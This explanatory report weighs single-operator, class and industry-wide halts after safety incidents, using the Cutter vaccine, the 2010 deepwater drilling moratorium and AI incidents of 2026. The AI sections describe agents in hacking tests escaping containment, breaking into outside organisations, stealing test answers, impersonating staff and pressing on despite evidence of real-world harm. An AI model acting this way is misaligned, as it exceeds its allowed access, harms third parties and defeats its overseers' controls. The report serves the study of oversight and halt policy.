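# Industry-wide versus single-operator halts after a safety incident

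## What a halt can cover and who can order it

After a serious accident in a hazardous industry, someone has to decide how much of that industry to stop. The accident might be an oil rig blowout, or one company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running code and using websites) breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Other companies are drilling similar wells or training similar models with no known problems. Stopping only the company that had the accident may leave the same danger at other companies, but stopping them all idles people who may have done nothing wrong. Regulators have faced versions of this choice in drilling, aviation, nuclear power, vaccines and laboratory research, and it arose in AI in 2026.

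An operator is the company or laboratory that runs the hazardous activity; in AI, that is the developer. A halt can take in one operator, some of them or all of them:

- A single-operator halt stops only the operator where the incident happened. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order took two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, out of use and left its rivals' models alone.
- A class halt stops every operator that shares a specific part, design, supplier or method with the one that failed. In 2019, after two crashes, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whichever airline flew it.
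- An industry-wide halt stops every operator doing the same kind of work, whether or not it had an incident, as the US government did with its 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling.

A class halt becomes industry-wide if every operator uses the method or component that failed. The leading AI developers all train their models partly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), so a halt on operators that use it would stop frontier training, the training of the most capable models, at all of them. A halt on operators with a particular faulty network filter might cover only one company. How many operators a class halt covers therefore depends largely on how precisely investigators can describe the cause.

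An industry-wide halt also needs a definition of "the same kind of work", or it would cover students training small models on a laptop. One option is to set a capability threshold. OpenAI's own monitoring rules, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apply to tool-using training and tests for any model at least as capable as one called Sol.

### New work, old work, place and time

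An order can forbid only new work, or it can also stop work already under way. A drilling crew has to secure a half-drilled well before leaving it. An AI developer can stop more easily, because it can save a copy of a half-trained model and resume later, losing mostly time and the use of very expensive computers. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one form of training on models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that after another incident, in September, OpenAI abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh run.

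Halts also differ in how many activities they cover. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The September halt was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models ("inference" means running a model to get output from it). A narrow halt disrupts less work, but it only makes sense if the operator knows which activity is dangerous. In September, OpenAI had just learned that it was wrong about one of its main controls, since the model had reached the live internet and OpenAI's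 safety argument had assumed it could not.

A government's order normally binds operators within its own borders, but it can have effects abroad. The June order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign staff at Anthropic's US offices, could access the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

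A halt can run for a fixed term or last until the operator passes a test, known as a restart condition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for a fixed six months, but none did. OpenAI's September halt had a restart condition. The company would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses. A fixed term lets everyone plan, but it can end before the cause is known. A restart condition avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge whether the operator has met it, and in September OpenAI made that judgment itself. Within days the company argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of trial-and-reward training.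 That would make something like a restart condition a permanent rule, with or without an incident.

### Which AI work stops

"Pausing AI" can mean halting training, testing, a developer's internal use of its models, or public release. A halt on one of these can leave the others unaffected.

Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Developers first train a model on huge collections of text and later use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools and a computer, and a grader scores the results. A model can therefore do damage before its training is finished. In the September incident, OpenAI had confined a research model to a stored, offline copy of the web, but during training the model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot.

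Testing, or evaluation, means setting a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Tests for dangerous skills can be dangerous themselves, since a test of hacking ability needs a model that is trying to hack something. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's agents, too, escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. But a halt on testing is an awkward remedy, because testing is also how developers learn whether a model is safe to restart. OpenAI dealt with this by moving its safety and alignment work into its newly secured systems first. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.)

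OpenAI has also once halted internal use, in which a developer's own staff work with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, in limited use by staff, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used those failures to develop new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored access in a limited form. A halt like this can go unnoticed outside the company, but it may still slow the developer's work, because developers increasingly use their models to do the research that goes into the next ones.

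A developer can hold back public release by degrees. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to select partners first and slowing the release of others, but neither was stopping its work. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it after release, as Anthropic did in June. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

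The right halt depends on where the harm comes from. Halting a model's release deals with most of the risk that customers will misuse it, but does nothing about harm the model causes unprompted inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, drew the same distinction. It required safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for releasing them. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking.

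An outsider who orders a company to stop training a model will find that order much harder to enforce than an order to withdraw one. Anyone with an account can check whether a model has been withdrawn, but checking whether training has stopped takes access to the company's computers or staff.

### Who can order a halt

An operator has more control over its own work than anyone else who can order a halt, but it can't halt a rival. It can stop any kind of work, in every country where it has computers, without asking permission or proving anything to a judge. It can also act fast, at least in principle. During the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI now has a central system, described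 in *Control Room* (2026), that it says cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. An operator that halts its own work bears the resulting losses.

A regulator can halt the competitors of the operator that had the incident, as far as its statute allows. Aviation and nuclear authorities license every operator in their country, so they can stop one, several or all of them under much the same powers. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

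The Commerce Department's June order shows how a government can act without such an institution, in this case by using export law. The order's two legal grounds were a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considered both a stretch. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and three of its own advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, held that remote access to software on someone else's servers is not an export. The order was a private letter to one company. Commerce could order a class halt by publishing a control on all models above some technical threshold, but export law barely covers training unless foreign staff are doing it. The order lasted from June 12 to June 30, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce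 Department terminated export controls* (2026).

Legal power also has little effect if nobody wants to use it. In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump later told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Courts act only when somebody sues, and an injunction ordinarily binds only the parties to the case, so a judge who stopped one developer would leave the others free to carry on. Courts can probably affect more companies by lifting a halt than by imposing one, because when a judge strikes down a regulator's order, it usually no longer applies to anyone it covered. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the June order set aside, arguing among other things that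 Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Competitors can also agree among themselves to stop. An agreement can cross borders more easily than a regulator's order, since a company in any country can sign it, but it binds only the companies that sign. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out one design for what amounts to a class halt by contract. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

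In the United States, the obstacle to a joint halt is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Felstead thinks a formal promise to pause could count as an agreement to limit output, which courts ordinarily rule illegal without considering the reasons for it. A developer that stops alone runs little of that risk because it has made no agreement. In September 2026, paying chatbot users sued four developers over an alleged deal to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. If Congress required developers to stop at a given danger level, most of the problem would disappear, because they would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with each other. Felstead saw no sign of such a law coming soon.

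### What the choice turns on

Three considerations bear on which scope to choose, and they can pull in different directions.

The case for stopping only one company weakens as it becomes more likely that other operators share the fault that caused the incident. There were early hints of a shared fault in 2026, when Anthropic also paused training and Fortune (2026) found the two companies' accounts of what had gone wrong with their agents similar. Similar accounts are only a hint, because two companies can describe their problems in similar terms and still have different vulnerabilities in their networks.

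A halt also affects competition. Work may move from the halted operator to one still running (displaced work), and if the second operator is less careful, the halt has made things worse. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. An industry-wide halt avoids this among the operators it covers. It also keeps the operator that had the accident from losing ground to its rivals, even though that accident prompted the halt.

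The third is who can fairly be made to stop. An operator whose carelessness caused an accident has little ground to object if it is halted while others keep working, but an operator that wasn't involved has good reason to object to being halted, unless its own work has the same fault. The June order left this unsettled. Anthropic maintained that the weakness in its models was minor and common to other developers' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted soon after the order that it was unclear why the government had singled the company out, and that Commerce had published neither the order nor its reasons. If Anthropic was right, it would have been fair to halt either every model with the weakness or none of them. Outsiders couldn't tell, because nobody had shown them whether the other models shared it.

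## Finding out whether other operators share the fault

The argument over the June order depended on whether other developers' models had the weakness that the government objected to in Anthropic's, which somebody could have checked. The same question arises after any serious accident. Answering it can take weeks, so officials often have to decide on a halt before they know.

### From evidence to a list of names

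To find out whether other operators share the fault, investigators first preserve the evidence and name a suspected cause, then list the other operators that have it and get them to check for the fault.

Most of the evidence in an AI incident consists of transcripts of what the model did and wrote, network logs, the settings of the test environment, and a copy of the model itself. Some of this disappears unless someone saves it. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency and two security agencies, advises developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. This helps containment, but the machine may be gone by the time anyone suspects a problem, so the logs need to be saved before then. The model also needs to be kept so that investigators can rerun it. Anthropic later learned a good deal about its own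 incidents by rerunning its models from chosen points in the old transcripts and altering the evidence they saw, to find out what would have made them stop.

The suspected cause is a guess at this stage, but it has to be specific enough for another company to search for. An engineer with a hundred thousand logs can look for "a model reached the internet from a test that was meant to be sealed", but not for "unsafe AI". If the description is too narrow, a company with a slightly different version of the problem may truthfully report that it found nothing.

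Investigators can list the operators at risk more easily in some industries than in others. An aviation authority can look up who flies a given aircraft, but nobody keeps a comparable register of the software and contractors AI developers use, so investigators have to get the list from suppliers or the developers themselves. The developers also have to do most of the searching for the fault, because they hold the logs. The ten headings in NIST's guidance cover how an operator should handle its own incident, including telling affected parties, the government and the public, but none covers getting rivals to search for the same fault.

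### Conduct, equipment, supplier or technology

Which operators go on the list depends on what kind of fault investigators suspect.

- A fault of conduct is something the operator did badly, such as skipping a safety check. Rivals share it only if they have the same habits, and finding out usually takes an inspection.
- A fault of equipment lies in a part, a design or a piece of software. Everyone who has installed it has the fault, however careful they are, and purchase records show who they are.
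- A fault of a common supplier lies in how an outside firm does its work. The firm's customers all share it, and the firm knows who they are even if nobody else does.
- A fault of the technology itself comes with doing the work at all, given what anyone currently knows about doing it safely. An operator can't clear itself of this one by showing that it follows its procedures.

The first two kinds of fault point to a single-operator halt and a class halt, respectively. A supplier's fault also calls for a class halt, while a fault in the technology is the best argument for stopping the whole industry. But an accident can result from a combination of faults. Investigators who find that the operator was careless may stop looking and miss a weakness that all operators share.

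### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

On April 12, 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and mass vaccination began within days. Manufacturers made the vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Five companies had licences: Cutter Laboratories, Eli Lilly, Parke-Davis, Pitman-Moore and Wyeth.

About two weeks later, doctors in Illinois and California began reporting paralysis in children who had just been vaccinated. Polio was common enough that some vaccinated children would have caught it anyway, but the paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb, which suggested that the vaccine was the cause. The children had also all received Cutter's product. On April 27 federal health officials asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and Cutter did so at once, while the other four companies continued to supply theirs.

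Halting only Cutter's vaccine was reasonable on the evidence available, since every early case led back to that company. But officials did not know what, if anything, Cutter had done differently from the other manufacturers. More cases came in, and on May 7, ten days after the withdrawal, Surgeon General Leonard Scheele recommended suspending the whole vaccination programme. Federal scientists then reviewed the manufacturers' production and testing plant by plant. They began releasing vaccine again in mid-May, one company at a time, and the government tightened its safety tests.

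The epidemiologists Neal Nathanson and Alexander Langmuir later traced 260 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine, 192 of them paralytic. Ten or eleven people died, depending on the count. Of the 260, 94 had been vaccinated, 126 were family members of vaccinated children, and 40 had caught the virus in the wider community. Withdrawing the vaccine couldn't help people who would catch polio from a child already injected with it, so each day's delay did more harm than the number of doses given that day would suggest.

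Later evidence also linked a smaller number of cases to Wyeth's vaccine. With fewer cases, it is harder to separate the vaccine's effect from the polio already circulating, so the evidence against Wyeth is weaker than against Cutter. If Wyeth's vaccine did cause polio, a halt confined to Cutter would have left a second dangerous product in use. Cutter had its own failings, but part of the problem was the technology. Manufacturers found it hard to kill the virus reliably at factory scale, and the safety tests of the day could miss small amounts of live virus.

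Scheele stopped the other four companies without proof against them. He couldn't explain the cause, and all five companies used the same process. The suspension gave inspectors time to investigate before more children received the vaccine.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring how well they could hack, with some safeguards off, in a test environment with no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI then deactivated and stored in encrypted form where its researchers could not access it.

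Anthropic checked for the same thing, though no regulator had asked other developers to do so. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began on July 23 to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have got online. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations before it knew exactly what they meant. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on July 30. In each, the test instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed, so the incidents might have gone undiscovered without a deliberate search.

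Anthropic also named Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several of the leading developers, as the contractor whose test environment was involved in all three incidents. The search could then extend to Irregular's other customers. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had hacked a real website during one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4, as a separate matter from Hugging Face. Meta disclosed a case the next day, and Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google was the last of these developers to disclose. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that on September 18 the company confirmed three break-ins from May. Irregular said it had told all the relevant developers in late July.

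Meanwhile, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes a model that accidentally made its own task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up. An error in Anthropic's test software kept it from quitting, so it carried on, found a way onto the internet and got into an outside organisation's machine. The incident required at least two faults, one in the contractor's environment and one in Anthropic's software.

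Irregular's tests account for most of these cases, but not for the one that started the search:

| Whose models | Made public in 2026 | Who ran or built the test | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 21 | OpenAI | Found a flaw in third-party software |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | July 30 | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| OpenAI (one website) | August 4 | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
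| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Testers allowed it |
| Meta | August 5 | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | September 9 | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Google (three incidents) | September 18 | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but told them to attack only a simulated network. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no real-world harm. It paused its own riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*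 (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

Other cases did not involve Irregular. ComplexDiscovery reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fetched test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub because a list of permitted websites was too broad. In October, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, agents in an evaluation involving a different firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's site and impersonated members of staff.

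The list of Irregular's affected customers may also be incomplete. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that the company declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

### Ordinary lapses or a common hazard

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, more or less attributes the incidents to one careless contractor, arguing that four laboratories each losing control of a model would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured test environment is evidence about "supplier management". There are good reasons for this view. The break-ins during Irregular's tests mostly required only basic methods against poorly protected targets. Anthropic still believed in September, after a much longer investigation, that its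 four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. If the contractor's mistakes fully explain the incidents, the right response was a class halt on Irregular's tests until Irregular had fixed them, and developers that didn't use Irregular had no reason to stop.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the made-up name of a target company matched a real web address, and says they are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic reported that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected more generally in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". An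 open connection explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them.

Anthropic first explained the incidents in its July report by saying that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed it. On that basis, it called them closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model. By September, it had changed its mind and thought its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The most worrying case was Mythos 5. When researchers reran it with stronger hints that the outside world was real, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An investigation that ended in July would have classed the incidents as a supplier fault and not looked for other causes.

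The Hugging Face case is the hardest to explain as a contractor's mistake. Irregular was not involved, nobody had left a connection open, and the models got out on their own through a software flaw. That flaw might count as an equipment fault, shared by anyone running the same software. Patching it would close that route but would not make the models less likely to look for another. The British tests involved no mistake about internet access, although the institute thought its failure to say how agents could use that access may have contributed.

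*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, lists three conditions that the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases had in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. IST also asks whether the leading developers have crossed "a shared capability threshold", meaning that their models had all become good enough at hacking for old weaknesses to matter. At the time, IST had cases from only two developers. Cases involving Meta and Google have since been added, but both came through Irregular, so they mainly confirm that Irregular had a problem. They still give some support to the idea of a shared threshold, since two more companies' models attacked real systems once they could reach them.

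Irregular's own defence supports the view that operators share the hazard. Irregular argues that the incidents show nothing special about any particular model, because most frontier models would have found the target easy. That may excuse the individual developers, but it also means that the next contractor to leave a connection open could expect the same result with almost any model. NIST's guidance likewise tells developers to design their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". Badly configured test environments are common, and the software running inside them may now look for such faults.

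The hazard varies from model to model. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Google's model stopped once it realised it was inside real companies' systems. So the behaviour is not a fixed property of the technology, and a developer might train much of it away. However, 30% is still a lot, and Anthropic warned that results from a simulation might not carry over to the real world.

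On balance, there is good evidence of a shared fault in one activity, testing the hacking skills of capable agents with their safeguards off. Several developers and at least three separate testers had trouble with it within a few months. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that the controls failed in different ways at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, and that treating the failures as one would lead to the wrong repair. It is right about repairs, because a network patch at OpenAI would not fix a test that allows internet access on purpose. But a decision to halt can come before anyone has settled on a repair, as it did in 1955, and it can be based on a danger that several operators share even if each has to fix something different.

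The evidence is weaker for frontier training. Anthropic's second, much wider search covered reinforcement-learning environments as well as tests, and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. But OpenAI's escape in September happened during training, and Ortutay reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that the company was reviewing its agents' internet use in both training and evaluation. These facts justify asking every developer to search its training runs, though they don't yet show that the others would find the same fault.

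### How much one check can tell

Suppose an operator has had an accident and officials put the chance that its rivals share the fault at 0.30. They ask one rival to check. If the fault is shared, the check will find it with probability 0.80. If it isn't, there is still a 0.05 chance that the check will turn up something else that looks like the fault. These numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic works the same with any others.

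Imagine 1,000 accidents like this one. In 300 of them rivals share the fault, and the check finds it in 240. In the other 700 they don't, and the check raises a false alarm in 35. That makes 275 finds, of which 240 are real:

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.035) ≈ 0.87

The remaining 725 checks come back clean. In 60 of those the fault is there and the rival missed it:

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.665) ≈ 0.08

So one check moves officials' estimate from 30% to either 87% or 8%, and either result could reasonably change the scope of a halt. These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

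The clean result is that reassuring only because the search was good. If the rival would find a shared fault just 20% of the time, a clean check lowers the chance of one from 30% to only about 27%. If a search is just as likely to turn something up when there is no fault as when there is one, its result is not evidence either way.

| Chance that the check finds a shared fault | Chance of a shared fault after a find | After a clean check |
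|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An operator can easily run a weak search without realising it. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and reviewers recognised every incident, another operator that reviewed 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. It would need to review about 16,000 runs for an 80% chance. Real reviewers miss some incidents, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious.

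A large sample isn't enough either. By the same calculation, Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, was almost certain to catch a problem that common, and it caught three incidents. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had left the search to an AI agent to save time, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the incidents. Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents, which is a useful test of the method because a search that misses known cases shouldn't reassure anyone that there are no others.

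Asking more rivals helps if their searches don't all fail in the same way. A second clean check as good as the first would lower the chance from 8% to about 2%. But if both companies use the same tool and it misses the same kind of transcript at both, the second check adds little. The 1955 safety tests had this weakness. Five manufacturers could all pass a test too insensitive to detect small amounts of live virus.

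A vague description of the suspected cause also produces more false alarms. If officials ask a rival to look for anything alarming in a hundred thousand runs, it will probably find something whether or not it shares the fault. If the false-alarm rate in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.50, a find raises the chance that the rival shares the fault only to 41%. But a description that is too narrow can miss relevant incidents. Anthropic searched for models that had reached the internet from sealed tests, and found some. Had OpenAI's rivals searched only for break-outs through the particular software flaw behind the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic would have reported a clean result despite its three July incidents.

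## An industry-wide halt in practice: deepwater drilling in 2010

In 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out for reasons nobody yet understood, and the US government had to decide how widely to halt drilling. Inspectors checked other rigs and found very little wrong with them, but the government still stopped almost all new deepwater drilling. It lost in court and issued a second order three weeks later.

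### The blowout and the order to stop

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon lost control of BP's Macondo well, which the floating rig was drilling in about 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas surged up to the rig and exploded, killing eleven workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and steel blades on the seabed, was meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in such an emergency. It failed to stop the flow, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well on July 15.

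President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, 30 days to recommend new precautions. Salazar's department regulated offshore drilling. After the explosion, its inspectors visited 29 deepwater rigs in the Gulf and found no infractions on 27.

Salazar delivered his report, the Department of the Interior's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), on May 27. The body contained 22 safety recommendations. The executive summary added a six-month freeze on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs and an immediate stop to drilling on 33 permitted wells. Salazar ordered a six-month halt the next day. A notice to companies on May 30 applied it to water deeper than 500 feet, roughly the depth beyond which rigs have to float because they can't stand on the bottom.

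Most of the Gulf's oil industry kept running. According to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf* (2010), a report by several federal agencies, the order did not apply to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil or gas, or the more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. About 80,000 people worked offshore in the Gulf, fewer than 10,000 of them on the affected rigs. BP could also keep drilling its relief wells, which were intended to plug Macondo from below.

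### Why stop rigs that had passed inspection

Salazar's May order was a one-page memo with little explanation. He made the full case on July 12 in his *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), giving three reasons, each of which he thought sufficient on its own.

One reason for halting the whole industry was that nobody knew what had caused the blowout. The failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed, where investigators couldn't examine it. Only a few companies made blowout preventers, largely from standard components, so other operators' preventers might have the same defect as BP's. New tests on the relief wells had also found unexpected problems with the preventers there. Salazar thought it unlikely that only BP had such problems, but both relief wells were BP's, so the tests couldn't show whether other operators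 did. He gave the 27 clean inspections little weight because the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections.

His next reason was that no company knew how to stop a deepwater blowout quickly. BP had tried closing the preventer with underwater robots, lowering a dome over the leak, inserting a tube into the broken pipe and pumping heavy mud into the well. It still had not contained the oil after more than 80 days, even with help from other major oil companies. A House subcommittee had reviewed the response plans of five major companies and concluded that the others were no better prepared than BP.

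Finally, the ships and crews that would clean up a second spill were busy with the first. The companies' regional response plans all relied on the same equipment. In March, BP had projected that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900 barrels a day. The Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency had already relaxed their rules so that vessels reserved for spills in other regions could come to the Gulf.

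The shortage of clean-up equipment justified an industry-wide halt even if no other operator shared BP's fault. Even an operator with flawless equipment and careful staff had some chance of a blowout, and during the spill it had no credible way to clean one up. This reason for a halt would no longer apply once the spill was over.

Hornbeck Offshore Services and the other companies that sued ran supply vessels and shipyards that depended on deepwater drilling, but did not drill themselves. Together they employed more than 11,875 people. They argued that Salazar had acted arbitrarily and that losing contracts would do them harm that no later court award could undo.

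### The step from one rig to all of them

On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), barring the government from enforcing the halt. Because the injunction was preliminary, he had to decide only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. Under US administrative law, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it has found and the action it takes. Feldman accepted that the May report supported stricter rules, but he found no such connection between its findings and a halt of this size.

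Feldman understood the government to be arguing that, because one rig had failed and drilling is more difficult in deep water, every rig drilling a new well in more than 500 feet of water threatened serious and irreparable harm. He thought the government had offered nothing to support that inference. The report had analysed the Deepwater Horizon and BP, but not the dangers or safety records of the other rigs it proposed to stop. At least 19 other companies were operating deepwater rigs in the Gulf, and the government had assumed that all those rigs were dangerous "because one rig failed and although no one yet fully knows why".

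He also had narrower complaints. The report discussed the special difficulty of drilling beyond 1,000 feet, yet the order applied from 500 feet. The report did not explain why the new safety measures would take six months. Above all, Salazar appeared not to have considered alternatives, such as suspending each rig only until it complied with the new rules.

The government did have some evidence about other equipment. In one study, the cutting blades on three of six rigs failed to shear a sample of pipe at a set pressure. In a follow-up using 214 samples, 7.5% of the attempts failed. Feldman was not persuaded. He asked whether it was rational to say that all parts are flawed because some are, and added, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?"

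This is the weakest part of the ruling. The government had reason to halt all deepwater drilling if it couldn't tell which blowout preventers were defective, even if it believed some were sound. Inspections couldn't reliably identify the defective ones, since the Deepwater Horizon had passed them. The aeroplane comparison doesn't quite work for Feldman either, because regulators grounded every 737 MAX in 2019. The equivalent in the Gulf would have been a class-wide halt, much broader than stopping BP.

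In his July memo, Salazar replied that the statute allowed a suspension where there was a "threat" of serious harm, and did not require proof that the other operators had broken any rule. He wrote that "we simply do not know" whether BP's case was exceptional. Both men accepted that the evidence about the other rigs was thin. Feldman thought the government therefore had no grounds to stop them, but Salazar thought it could not justify letting them continue without better evidence.

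Cynthia Drew, a law professor at the University of Miami, criticised the ruling on other grounds in *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (2010). She argued that Feldman had paid too little attention to the authority Congress had given the Secretary to balance oil production against safety. She also pointed out that when he weighed the public interest, he considered mainly the economic harm of the halt and not the environmental harm of another spill. She faulted him for not citing *Chevron*, then the leading Supreme Court case on deferring to agencies. That objection is weaker now because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. *Chevron* also concerned how agencies interpret statutes, while Feldman's main complaint, which was correct on the May documents, was that Salazar hadn't explained his decision.

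### What the expert reviewers had agreed to

Feldman was also troubled by how the May report described its reviewers. The executive summary stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". That sentence came straight after the recommendation to halt drilling, so a reader would naturally assume the experts had endorsed the halt.

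They had not. Their joint protest, *Our Views Are Not Appropriately Represented* (Arnold, Bea, Baugh and colleagues, 2010), quoted the draft they had seen, which proposed a narrower halt. The draft would have put a six-month stop on permits for new exploratory wells in 1,000 feet of water or more. Drilling on the 33 existing wells would have paused only long enough for extra tests of the blowout preventers and of the barriers inside the wells. The final version stopped drilling on those wells for six months and covered new wells of any kind drilled from floating rigs.

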